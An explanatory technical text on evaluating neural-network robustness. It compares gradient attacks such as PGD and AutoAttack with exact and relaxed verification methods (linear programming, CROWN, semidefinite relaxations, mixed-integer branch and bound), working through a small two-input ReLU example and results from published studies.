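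Most of the computation therefore goes into attacks that fail. When the step size is fixed and each step depends only on the current point, PGD repeats itself forever once it returns to an earlier point. Doldo and colleagues stopped each run at the first repeated point. This left the measured accuracy unchanged on all twelve robustly trained models they tested. It cut the number of steps by 90 to 96 percent on eight of them, but by less than 2 percent on two others. Once a run repeats a point it will never succeed, but a run from another starting point still might.

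### Where PGD goes in the example network

Case A has adversarial examples at (1, 1) and (1, −1). At the starting point (0, 0), only h3 is active and the gradient of the margin is (0.5, 0). The loss rises as the margin falls, so the fast gradient step goes left to (−1, 0), where the margin is 0.3, and the attack fails. PGD from (0, 0) also fails, because the gradient is the same at each of its small steps left and it stops at the same point.

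From a random starting point, the outcome depends on which units are active there. If the steps are small, each of the four activation patterns leads to its own destination:

| Active units at the start | Share of the square | Direction | End of the run | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 50% | left | left-hand edge | 0.3 |
| h1, h3 | 21.875% | right and up | (1, 1) | −0.2 |
| h2, h3 | 21.875% | right and down | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
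| h1, h2, h3 | 6.25% | right | right-hand edge, x2 between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the last row, PGD reaches the correct edge but stops between the two adversarial corners. The margin on this part of the edge does not depend on x2, so the gradient's x2 component is zero and PGD does not move up or down.

An attack's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which it reaches an adversarial example. Here the basins cover 43.75 percent of the square, while the adversarial examples cover only 2 percent, so PGD is much better than random sampling at finding them. Raising b towards 0 shrinks the adversarial triangles but not the basins, because b does not affect the gradient.

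A single random start fails with probability 0.5625, so ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.5625^10, or about 0.3 percent. Someone who knew this figure could take ten failures as strong evidence of robustness.

For a real network, nobody knows what share of random starts succeed. Calculating it would require knowing where the adversarial examples are and which starting points lead to them, which is harder than the original problem. Failed runs give only an upper limit. If 1,000 random starts all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of starts succeed. But the true share could be zero or one in a million, and in the second case the network is vulnerable. Such small shares arise easily in high dimensions. If an attack on a 784-pixel image succeeds only when 20 particular pixels start in the correct half of their range, at most about one random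 start in a million will work.

Restarts have made little difference on robustly trained image classifiers. Doldo and colleagues let PGD jump to a new random point whenever it began to repeat itself, with a total of 500 steps per image. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, this changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. This could mean that few adversarial examples were left to find, or that the random starts kept leading PGD to the same points where the attack fails.

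### Masked gradients

An attack can also fail because the gradient carries no useful information. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this gradient masking and describes it as a common type of defence. It makes the network look robust without removing any adversarial examples.

Large scores alone can stop PGD from finding an adversarial example. If we multiply both scores in the example network by 1,000, the predicted class stays the same at every input, and so do the adversarial examples. In the original Case A, PGD from (0, 0.6) reaches the adversarial corner (1, 1). The margin at this starting point is 0.7, so in the scaled network it is 700. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is about e^−700, or 10^−304. The smallest positive number in ordinary single-precision arithmetic is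 about 10^−45, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

Using the scores directly avoids this failure. The gradient of the margin is 1,000 times larger in the scaled network but has the same signs, so PGD takes the same path as before. The attack by Carlini and Wagner, known as CW, works with scores for a similar reason. To make a network choose a target class t, it minimises the distance from the original input plus a penalty

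c·max(largest score of any other class − score of t, 0),

where the constant c sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the network prefers t. Carlini and colleagues say that scores worked better than probabilities in this formula.

Other defences mask gradients in different ways, such as using operations with no useful slope. For several years, masking misled researchers about which defences worked. Carlini and colleagues recount that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, more than half of those accepted at this leading machine-learning conference, turned out to be vulnerable within months. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls this an evaluation crisis in which masked gradients had inflated many robustness estimates.

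Researchers can test for gradient masking by computing adversarial examples on a different network and trying them on the defended one, since such examples often transfer. They can also run an attack that uses no gradients, or increase ε until every image should be misclassified. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) needed such checks because its training method deliberately shrinks the loss gradient, which could easily cause masking. Accuracy fell smoothly to 0 percent as ε grew, as expected if the attack was working.

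Passing these tests makes masking less likely, but it does not show that an attack finds every adversarial example. One can lie in a small basin even when all the gradients are informative. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have adversarial examples that strong gradient attacks do not find.

### Attack suites in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually combine several attacks, so that one may succeed where another fails. The standard suite is AutoAttack, which dates from 2020. In 2026 it is still the tool behind RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

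- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD, or APGD, is a form of PGD that adapts its step size and uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous step.
- APGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides one difference between scores by another. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged.
- FAB, which looks for the closest point at which the predicted class changes.
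- Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

The settings are fixed, so researchers can't weaken the attack by choosing them badly. A larger version adds more attacks, but in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* it raised the attack's success by only 0.08 percent and took more than five times as much computation.

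Plain PGD often comes close to the full suite. With 1,000 steps and no restarts, Doldo and colleagues came within 1 percentage point of the RobustBench figures on all but one of their five ImageNet models. The gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. Reports differ on how much APGD improves on PGD. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) reports that AutoAttack's developers found a significant gain from adaptive steps. But when Doldo and colleagues compared the two attacks on seven models, plain PGD found more adversarial examples on five. On one model, 56.48 percent of images withstood APGD but only 45.02 percent withstood PGD. This may be partly because APGD had to divide its 500 steps per image among five starts, while PGD could use all 500 in one run.

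No single attack is best in every case. *AttackBench* (2024) ran 102 implementations of gradient attacks in 815 experiments and scored each against the best result that any of them achieved on each image, and none reached 100 percent.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score to build attack suites for a chosen amount of computation. They counted each forward or backward pass as one query and repeatedly gave more queries to the attack that improved the score most per query. They built the suites on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. For l-infinity perturbations and 12,000 queries per image, their suite equalled or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. The improvement was small, since AutoAttack already scored between 98.3 and 99.7 percent on these models.

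About 8,700 of the 12,000 queries went to random restarts. This is consistent with the small effect Doldo and colleagues measured. Each restart adds little, but restarting may still be the best use of the remaining queries once the main runs have converged.

A score near 100 percent means an attack comes close to the best known attacks, which may all miss the same adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack because a high measured accuracy can reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Their own suites reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the benchmark is still a collection of attacks.

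### Adversarial error: PGD against exact answers

The clearest measurement of what PGD misses dates from 2017. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and a complete solver, which encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images. Four of their networks had the same convolutional architecture, each trained to be provably robust at a different ε. The solver settled every image for all four:

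| ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 of 249 (11%) |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any attack, since these need no perturbation. At ε = 0.1, the difference between 4.11 and 4.38 percent is small, but it means that PGD missed about one in nine of the images that a perturbation could turn into errors. At ε = 0.4, it missed more than two in five.

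The same happened with a network trained on PGD examples. At ε = 0.1, PGD found an error of 9.03 percent, and the exact value was 9.74 percent. For a larger convolutional network at ε = 0.3, the solver ran out of time on a few images, but it showed that the adversarial error was at least 24.12 percent, while PGD had found 19.70 percent.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. They explain this with basins of attraction. If the nearest adversarial example is almost at the edge of the box, adversarial examples probably fill little of the box, and fewer starting points are likely to lead to them. This is only a tendency, as the unchanged basins in the example network show.

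At equal minimum distortion, PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger ε. Tjeng and colleagues conclude from this pattern that one could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the permitted distance.

These results are for PGD as researchers used it in 2017, and a modern suite of attacks would probably miss fewer images. A few later attacks found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. One of them, from Croce, Rauber and Hein's *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), searches a ReLU network's linear regions instead of following its gradient. Accuracy under this attack was similar to that under PGD and CW or significantly lower, so PGD and CW had overestimated the robustness of some networks.

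### Minimum distortion and a test of adversarial training

Carlini and colleagues asked how close an attack comes to the smallest possible perturbation. They tried to turn each of ten MNIST images into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases. The network had three layers with 24 hidden neurons each and was 97 percent accurate. The CW attack supplied the starting example for each of Reluplex's binary searches. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the network trained with PGD examples.

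On the adversarially trained copy, Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 l-infinity searches. The average distance was 0.211 for CW and 0.193 for the provably closest examples. The average improvement per case was about 12 percent, the same as on the ordinary network. In some cases, the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent below the attack's result.

In the worst cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the closest adversarial example, as it does at (0, 0) in Case A. A small first step in the correct direction was enough for the attack to find the true minimum, but random first steps did not help much. Poor results also tended to occur on the same images, which an average over a test set can hide. For one image of a 9, the closest adversarial examples were 21 to 47 percent nearer than the ones the attack found, depending on the target digit.

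The experiment also tested whether adversarial training makes networks more robust or only defeats known attacks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. These minima are proved, so no future attack can undo the improvement on these cases. But in 7 of the 35 cases the minimum distortion fell, by 12.8 percent on average. The 35 cases also come from only ten images and may not be typical, since they are the ones Reluplex could finish.

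AutoAttack leaves similar gaps on small networks. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) took the smallest perturbation that AutoAttack had found for each of 40 images on three MNIST networks. A complete solver then searched for smaller ones for up to 30 minutes, lowering the limit on perturbation size by 2 percent at a time. It found a smaller perturbation in 53.3 percent of the 120 cases. The average reduction was 26.3 percent and the largest was 58 percent. The solver searched only for perturbations that produced the same wrong class as AutoAttack's, so even smaller ones that produce other classes may exist.

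### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies rarely have exact answers for a whole test set, but they can put an upper bound on the number of images for which an attack missed an adversarial perturbation. When an image withstands the attack, either it is robust or the attack missed a perturbation that exists. If a verifier proves that some of these images are robust, the attack can have missed perturbations only for the others.

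Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. They used AutoAttack and the complete solver α,β-CROWN:

| Dataset | ε | Withstood AutoAttack | Proved robust | Most that AutoAttack can have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
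| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most two of the 10,000 test images. The larger gaps include images on which the solver reached its time limit, so they do not show that AutoAttack did worse. At ε = 0.3, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.66% of images, compared with 3.09% for PGD in the experiment by Tjeng and colleagues. The networks were different, so the stronger attack may not be the only reason for the improvement.

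The limit is useful only if the verifier can prove some images robust. Melis and colleagues also tested networks trained only with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 72.41 percent of images withstood AutoAttack, more than for the verifiable network. But the solver could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each, so the true share of robust images could be close to 72.41 percent or far below it.

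Exact procedures also use gradient attacks, since finding an adversarial example quickly makes a proof attempt unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers often run such an attack before the slower search for a proof. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) ran the fast gradient method and its iterated form before an incomplete verifier. The attacks found adversarial examples for 40 percent of 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, in less than 0.1 seconds each. The average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. Skipping verification for 40 percent of the images explains this reduction only if the verifier would have taken far longer on those images than on the others.

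## Linear programming: searching one activation pattern or relaxing them all

Because linear constraints cannot represent a ReLU exactly, a linear program must either fix the activation pattern or relax the ReLUs. Fixing the pattern can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out in other patterns. Relaxing every unstable ReLU covers all patterns and can prove robustness, but the solutions may not correspond to real adversarial examples.

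### Searching the starting input's pattern

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) first run the network on the starting input and record which ReLUs are active. They then require every ReLU to stay in its recorded state and a chosen wrong class to score at least as high as every other class. The linear program minimises a variable t, with no coordinate allowed to move by more than t.

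In the example network, only h3 is active at (0, 0). The Case A margin for this pattern is 0.8 + 0.5·x1, so its lowest value inside the square is 0.3, on the left-hand edge. The search misses the adversarial corners because they belong to other patterns. If the search is allowed to leave the square, the margin reaches zero at x1 = −1.6. The linear program then gives a distance of 1.6, which is a valid upper bound on the minimum distortion but almost twice the true value of 0.867.

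In Case B the linear program has no solution because the pattern ends at x1 = −2, where h3 switches off, and the margin there is still 0.2. The pattern therefore contains no adversarial example at any distance, although other patterns contain some at distances just above 1.133.

Even one pattern can contain adversarial examples that simple attacks miss. Bastani and colleagues tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 of its 255 brightness levels (ε of about 0.078). The linear program found adversarial examples for 7.15 percent of test images. An earlier attack based on the optimisation method L-BFGS found them for 1.32 percent, and the fast gradient method found them for one image in 10,000. On a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, the linear program succeeded for 61.5 percent of images. These comparisons did not include PGD, which can move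 from one pattern to another as it recalculates the gradient.

The search took about 1.5 seconds per MNIST image, roughly as long as L-BFGS. It first solved the problem with only the equations, then repeatedly added the inequalities that the solution violated and solved again until none were violated. Solving with all the constraints from the start took more than two minutes.

The same experiment showed that testing a defence with the attack used in training can be misleading. After two rounds of retraining on L-BFGS examples, the L-BFGS success rate fell from 1.32 to 0.99 percent, but the linear program's rate barely changed, from 7.15 to 6.97 percent. Retraining on the linear program's own examples lowered its rate to 5.03 percent.

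### The triangle relaxation

A proof of robustness has to cover every activation pattern. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, does this by replacing each unstable ReLU with three inequalities. If its input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its edges follow the graph of the ReLU, and the third joins the graph's endpoints. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Its area is |l|·u/2, so halving both bounds divides the area by four. Stable ReLUs don't require a triangle because they are already linear.

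The bounds l and u usually come from interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case for each term of a weighted sum separately. For z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 on the square, this gives l = −2.5 and u = 1.5. The bounds are exact in the first layer because the input coordinates vary independently.

Later layers lose this independence. In Case B, interval arithmetic combines the highest values of h1 and h2, both 1.5, with the lowest value of h3, which is 1. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.2 + 0.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.3. But no single input produces all three values, because h1 reaches 1.5 only at (1, 1), h2 reaches it only at (1, −1), and h3 falls to 1 only on the left-hand edge.

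The linear program does better because the same x1 and x2 appear in all its constraints. The upper edges of the two triangles are h1 ≤ 0.375(z1 + 2.5) and h2 ≤ 0.375(z2 + 2.5). Adding them cancels x2:

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.375(x1 + x2 + 2) + 0.375(x1 − x2 + 2) = 0.75·x1 + 1.5.

Since h3 = x1 + 2 on the square, the margin is 1.2 + 0.5·x1 − h1 − h2, which is at least −0.3 − 0.25·x1. The lowest value is −0.55, on the right-hand edge. A solver might return the point (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.125. In the real network both units output 0.5 there and the margin is 0.7, so the solution is spurious.

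Neither method can prove that Case B is robust at ε = 1, but both succeed for smaller boxes:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Proves Case B robust for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −2.3 | 0.489 |
| Linear program with triangles | −0.55 | 0.78 |
| Exact | 0.2 | 1.133 |

Ehlers also uses the linear program to tighten the triangles. The method adds the constraint that the network gives a wrong answer, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, and the process can be repeated. In Case B this tightening changes nothing, because the relaxation allows a negative margin at all four corners of the square, so z1 and z2 keep their full ranges.

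### Why the gap grows with depth

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* identifies several sources of error. Each unstable ReLU adds error. The bounds l and u do not capture how the values of neurons in the same layer depend on one another. Errors also accumulate, because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next.

Adding a second layer to the example network would show this. Suppose it contains the unit h4 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.6). On the real square, h1 + h2 never exceeds 1.5, so h4 is always inactive. But the linear program allows h1 + h2 to reach 2.25, which gives h4's input an upper bound of 0.65, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.4. Both methods therefore treat h4 as unstable. The bounds for a third layer would then have to include the effects of outputs that h4 can never produce, so they would be wider, and more of that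 layer's ReLUs might appear unstable.

Tjeng and colleagues found a larger gap for the deeper of two small MNIST classifiers, each with 20 units per hidden layer and no robust training. On average, even a full linear program's lower bound was less than half the true minimum distortion.

### Bound propagation

Computing the tightest bounds requires solving two linear programs per neuron. Vidal and Ferry note that solvers are getting faster, partly because they make better use of GPUs. But a large network can have millions of neurons. Bound propagation computes bounds without a solver.

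One widely used version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It places each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

a·z ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. Any a in this range gives a valid lower line, and the area between that line and the ReLU is ((1 − a)·u² + a·l²)/2. CROWN minimises this area by choosing a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. For h1 and h2 in the example, u is 1.5 and |l| is 2.5, so a is 0.

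The calculation then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. Neither replacement can raise the result, so it remains a lower bound.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
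4. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

The result is a linear function w·x + c that never exceeds the margin inside the box. Its lowest value over a box centred on x0 is

w·x0 + c − ε(|w1| + … + |wn|),

by the same reasoning as for the fast gradient step. In Case B the function is −0.3 − 0.25·x1, and the bound is −0.55.

This bound equals the linear program's because h1 and h2 both have negative weights, so the calculation uses only their upper lines. For an output with a positive weight, the linear program can use h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z together, while CROWN uses a single line, so CROWN's bound may be looser.

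CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and it finds them by running the same procedure on each layer in turn. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues computed a bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the two lines.

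Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, gives both lines the same slope. Choosing the lower slope separately took about twice as long but raised the average certified l-infinity distance by 21 percent on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and by 26 percent on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The distances were still very small, about 0.01 for MNIST and 0.0017 for CIFAR-10. Current complete solvers optimise the slopes and combine bound propagation with case splits.

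### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

Better slopes alone cannot close the gap. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proves that no method which relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input, can give a better bound than the full linear program with triangles. These methods include dual methods, which attach a multiplier to each constraint. Many choices of multipliers give a valid lower bound, but the best choice only matches the linear program. So no such method can improve on −0.55 for Case B at ε = 1.

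To find out how much this matters in practice, the same study solved the full linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. It compared the results with those of a fast dual method, which gives the same bounds as CROWN when both use the same slopes. The following results are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A range in the third column means that the complete solver reached its one-hour limit on some images.

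| Training | ε | Exact adversarial error | Upper bound, full linear program | Upper bound, fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For the relaxation | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first two rows, solving the linear programs in full lowers the upper bound by about 10 percentage points. The bound is still at least 17 points too high for the ordinary network and at least 27 points too high for the one trained on PGD examples.

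The gap also appears in minimum distortion. For MNIST networks trained normally or on PGD examples, the smallest distortion PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times the bound. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap is because PGD overestimates the minimum distortion.

### Tighter relaxations

A relaxation can exceed this limit by using more information than the range of each z. In the example, h1 depends on both x1 and x2 and can reach 1.5 only if both are 1, so on the square h1 ≤ 0.75(1 + x1) and h1 ≤ 0.75(1 + x2). Likewise, h2 ≤ 0.75(1 + x1) and h2 ≤ 0.75(1 − x2). Adding these four constraints raises the Case B bound from −0.55 to −0.3.

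*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also tightens the relaxation of single neurons. Its fast propagation algorithm outperformed the best algorithm possible under the earlier limit.

Constraints that cover several neurons together can be tighter still. In the example, h1 and h2 cannot both be large, and

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.75(1 + x1)

holds everywhere on the square. The left-hand side is convex and equals the right-hand side at all four corners, so it cannot exceed it anywhere in between. With this one inequality, the margin is at least 0.45 − 0.25·x1, and the lowest value is 0.2. This is the exact answer, and it proves that Case B is robust. But even 300 unstable ReLUs form 44,850 pairs, so a verifier for a real network usually has to select which groups to constrain.

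Semidefinite relaxations cover all pairs at once. They start from an exact description of the ReLU, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last equation forces h to be 0 or z. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix. Actual products always form a positive semidefinite matrix, one with no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation keeps this condition but drops the requirement that the entries be actual products. The matrix becomes very large, with 1,285 rows and columns for 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons.

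In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) developed a compromise that needs less computation. They keep the triangles and add at most 32 products per hidden layer in their standard setting, chosen mainly among neurons with wide input ranges and a strong influence on the margin. If p stands for the product of two variables, and q and r for their squares, the relaxation requires p² ≤ q·r. This is a second-order cone constraint, which is much easier to handle than a condition on the whole matrix. Four linear inequalities also limit each p according to the bounds on its two factors.

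They compared the three relaxations on an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.1. The linear relaxation proved 12.31 percent of the images robust, the second-order cone relaxation 52.31 percent and the semidefinite relaxation 86.15 percent. Since 90 percent withstood PGD, the semidefinite relaxation left little room for improvement, but it took 329 minutes per image, compared with 0.31 minutes for the cone relaxation. Trying the faster relaxations first for each wrong class, and using the semidefinite one only where they failed, reduced the average to as little as 45 minutes without losing any proofs.

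The semidefinite relaxation probably has an advantage on this network, because the network was trained with a semidefinite bound. The linear result may also be unusually poor, since in the experiments on the relaxation limit, the full linear program proved about 40 percent of test images robust at the same ε for another MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons.

### Training a network for the relaxation

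A relaxation gives much better results on a network trained to suit it. This training computes the loss from the relaxation's worst-case bound instead of the network's actual output. Because the bound depends on the weights, gradient descent can adjust them to tighten it.

In the table above, the full linear program overestimates the adversarial error by less than 3 percentage points on the networks trained for the relaxation. Many of the ReLUs in such networks become stable. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. On average, 546 ReLUs were unstable in the network trained on PGD examples and 121 in the network trained with a linear relaxation.

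Even a loose relaxation can work well for training. Maleki and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained with interval arithmetic on 300 images at ε = 0.1. Using their cone relaxation, they proved the network robust on 88.33 percent of the images, while 88.67 percent withstood PGD, a difference of one image.

This training can reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. The two-layer network trained for the relaxation at ε = 0.3 misclassified 39.22 percent of unperturbed MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, the networks that Maleki and colleagues trained for provable robustness at ε = 2/255 classified only 42 to 59.5 percent of unperturbed images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network that Bastani and colleagues attacked, which was much deeper and not trained for robustness, classified 91.31 percent correctly.

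The tighter bounds may also hold only up to the ε used in training. In one network trained with a linear relaxation at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues saw the number of unstable ReLUs rise sharply once ε exceeded 0.102. Maleki and colleagues found a similar effect in a network trained with a combination of CROWN and interval bounds at ε = 0.1. At that ε, they proved 94.33 percent of images robust with the cone relaxation, and 94.67 percent withstood PGD. At ε = 0.15, those figures fell to 8 and 32 percent.

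## Mixed-integer programming: one yes-or-no variable for each undecided ReLU

The triangle relaxation is inexact because it allows points that are not on the ReLU's graph. A mixed-integer program excludes those points by giving each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and indicates whether the unit is active.

### Encoding a ReLU exactly

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU and h its output, and let l and u be bounds on z with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues replace h = max(0, z) with a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four linear inequalities:

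- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≥ 0

Trying both values of a shows that the encoding is exact.

If a = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. Because h ≥ z, this case requires z ≤ 0. The remaining inequality, h ≤ z − l, holds because z is at least l.

If a = 1, the inequality h ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z. Because h ≥ 0, this case is possible only if z ≥ 0. The remaining inequality, h ≤ u, holds because z ≤ u.

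The permitted pairs of z and h are therefore exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. A stable ReLU needs no extra variable, since it always follows the same equation, either h = z or h = 0.

Now suppose that a can take any value from 0 to 1. The inequality h ≤ u·a requires a ≥ h/u, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) requires a ≤ 1 − (h − z)/|l|. A suitable a exists exactly when

h/u ≤ 1 − (h − z)/|l|,

which rearranges to h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the top edge of the triangle, and h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are the other two edges. A solver that starts by dropping the whole-number requirement therefore starts from the triangle relaxation.

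### Maxima, wrong classes and distances

The same technique can encode the largest of several values v1, …, vm, which is needed for max-pooling and for finding the highest score among the wrong classes. Each value vi has bounds li and ui and its own 0-or-1 variable ai. The variables must add up to 1, and the maximum y must satisfy, for every i,

y ≥ vi and y ≤ vi + (1 − ai)(Ui − li),

where Ui is the largest upper bound among the other values. If ai = 1, the two inequalities give y = vi. If ai = 0, the upper limit on y is at least Ui, so it excludes nothing. A value whose upper bound is no higher than another value's lower bound cannot exceed that value, so one can leave it out.

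To search for an adversarial example, one adds the condition that the correct class scores less than the maximum of the others. Solving a separate problem for each wrong class avoids encoding the maximum. The program can also include conditions on the ratio of two classes' probabilities, because these are linear in the scores. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) note in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is at least ln α higher.

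To find the minimum distortion, the solver minimises a distance instead of the margin. Let x be the original input and x' the perturbed one. For l-infinity distance, the solver minimises a variable t subject to t ≥ x'j − xj and t ≥ xj − x'j for every coordinate j. For l1 distance, each coordinate has its own variable δj in place of t, with the same two constraints, and the solver minimises the sum of the δj. Neither distance requires more 0-or-1 variables. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must support quadratic objectives.

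The choice of distance affects which adversarial examples the solver finds. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, minimised l1 distance on small digit classifiers. They required the wrong digit's output to be at least 20 percent larger than any other, and changing two or three pixels was often enough. When they also limited the change in each pixel to 0.2, the solver had to alter more pixels.

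### Solving Case B by branch and bound

In Case B, the margin on the square is 1.2 + 0.5·x1 − h1 − h2. The unit h3 is always active there, so the program needs only two 0-or-1 variables, one for h1 and one for h2. The solver begins with both relaxed and then splits on h1 and h2 in turn:

| h1 | h2 | Lowest margin in the linear program | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed | relaxed | −0.55 | right-hand edge |
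| inactive | relaxed | −0.05 | (−1, −1) |
| active | relaxed | −0.55 | (1, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0.7 | left-hand edge |
| inactive | active | 0.2 | (1, −1) |
| active | inactive | 0.2 | (1, 1) |
| active | active | 0.7 | right-hand edge |

With h1 inactive, for example, h1 is 0 and the triangle for h2 gives h2 ≤ 0.375(x1 − x2 + 2). The margin is then at least 0.45 + 0.125·x1 + 0.375·x2, which has a minimum of −0.05 at (−1, −1). This solution is spurious because the linear program allows h2 = 0.75 at this corner, while in the real network h2 is 0 and the margin is 0.7.

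The solver cannot stop after the first split because both parts still have negative bounds. After splitting on h2 as well, all four parts have positive bounds, so Case B is robust and its lowest margin is 0.2.

This took seven linear programs, although checking the four activation patterns directly would have taken only four. Branch and bound saves work when a bound becomes positive before the solver has split on every unstable ReLU. If a network has 300 unstable ReLUs and the bound on a branch is positive after ten splits, the solver can skip the 2^290 activation patterns in that branch. In Case B with ε = 0.75, the relaxation proves robustness without any splits.

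Tighter constraints can also shorten the search. When h1 is active, x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, which narrows the range of h2's input from [−2.5, 1.5] to [−2, 1]. The new range raises the bound for that part from −0.55 to −0.3. Adding the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 0.75(1 + x1) from the previous section raises the first bound to 0.2, so one linear program is enough. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, because it cuts off spurious solutions without excluding real ones. Vidal and Ferry list cutting planes among the many techniques whose gradual improvement has made modern solvers fast.

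In Case A, every value in the table is 0.4 lower. When the solver makes h1 active, the linear program returns (1, 1). Running the network on this point gives a margin of −0.2, so the search can end there.

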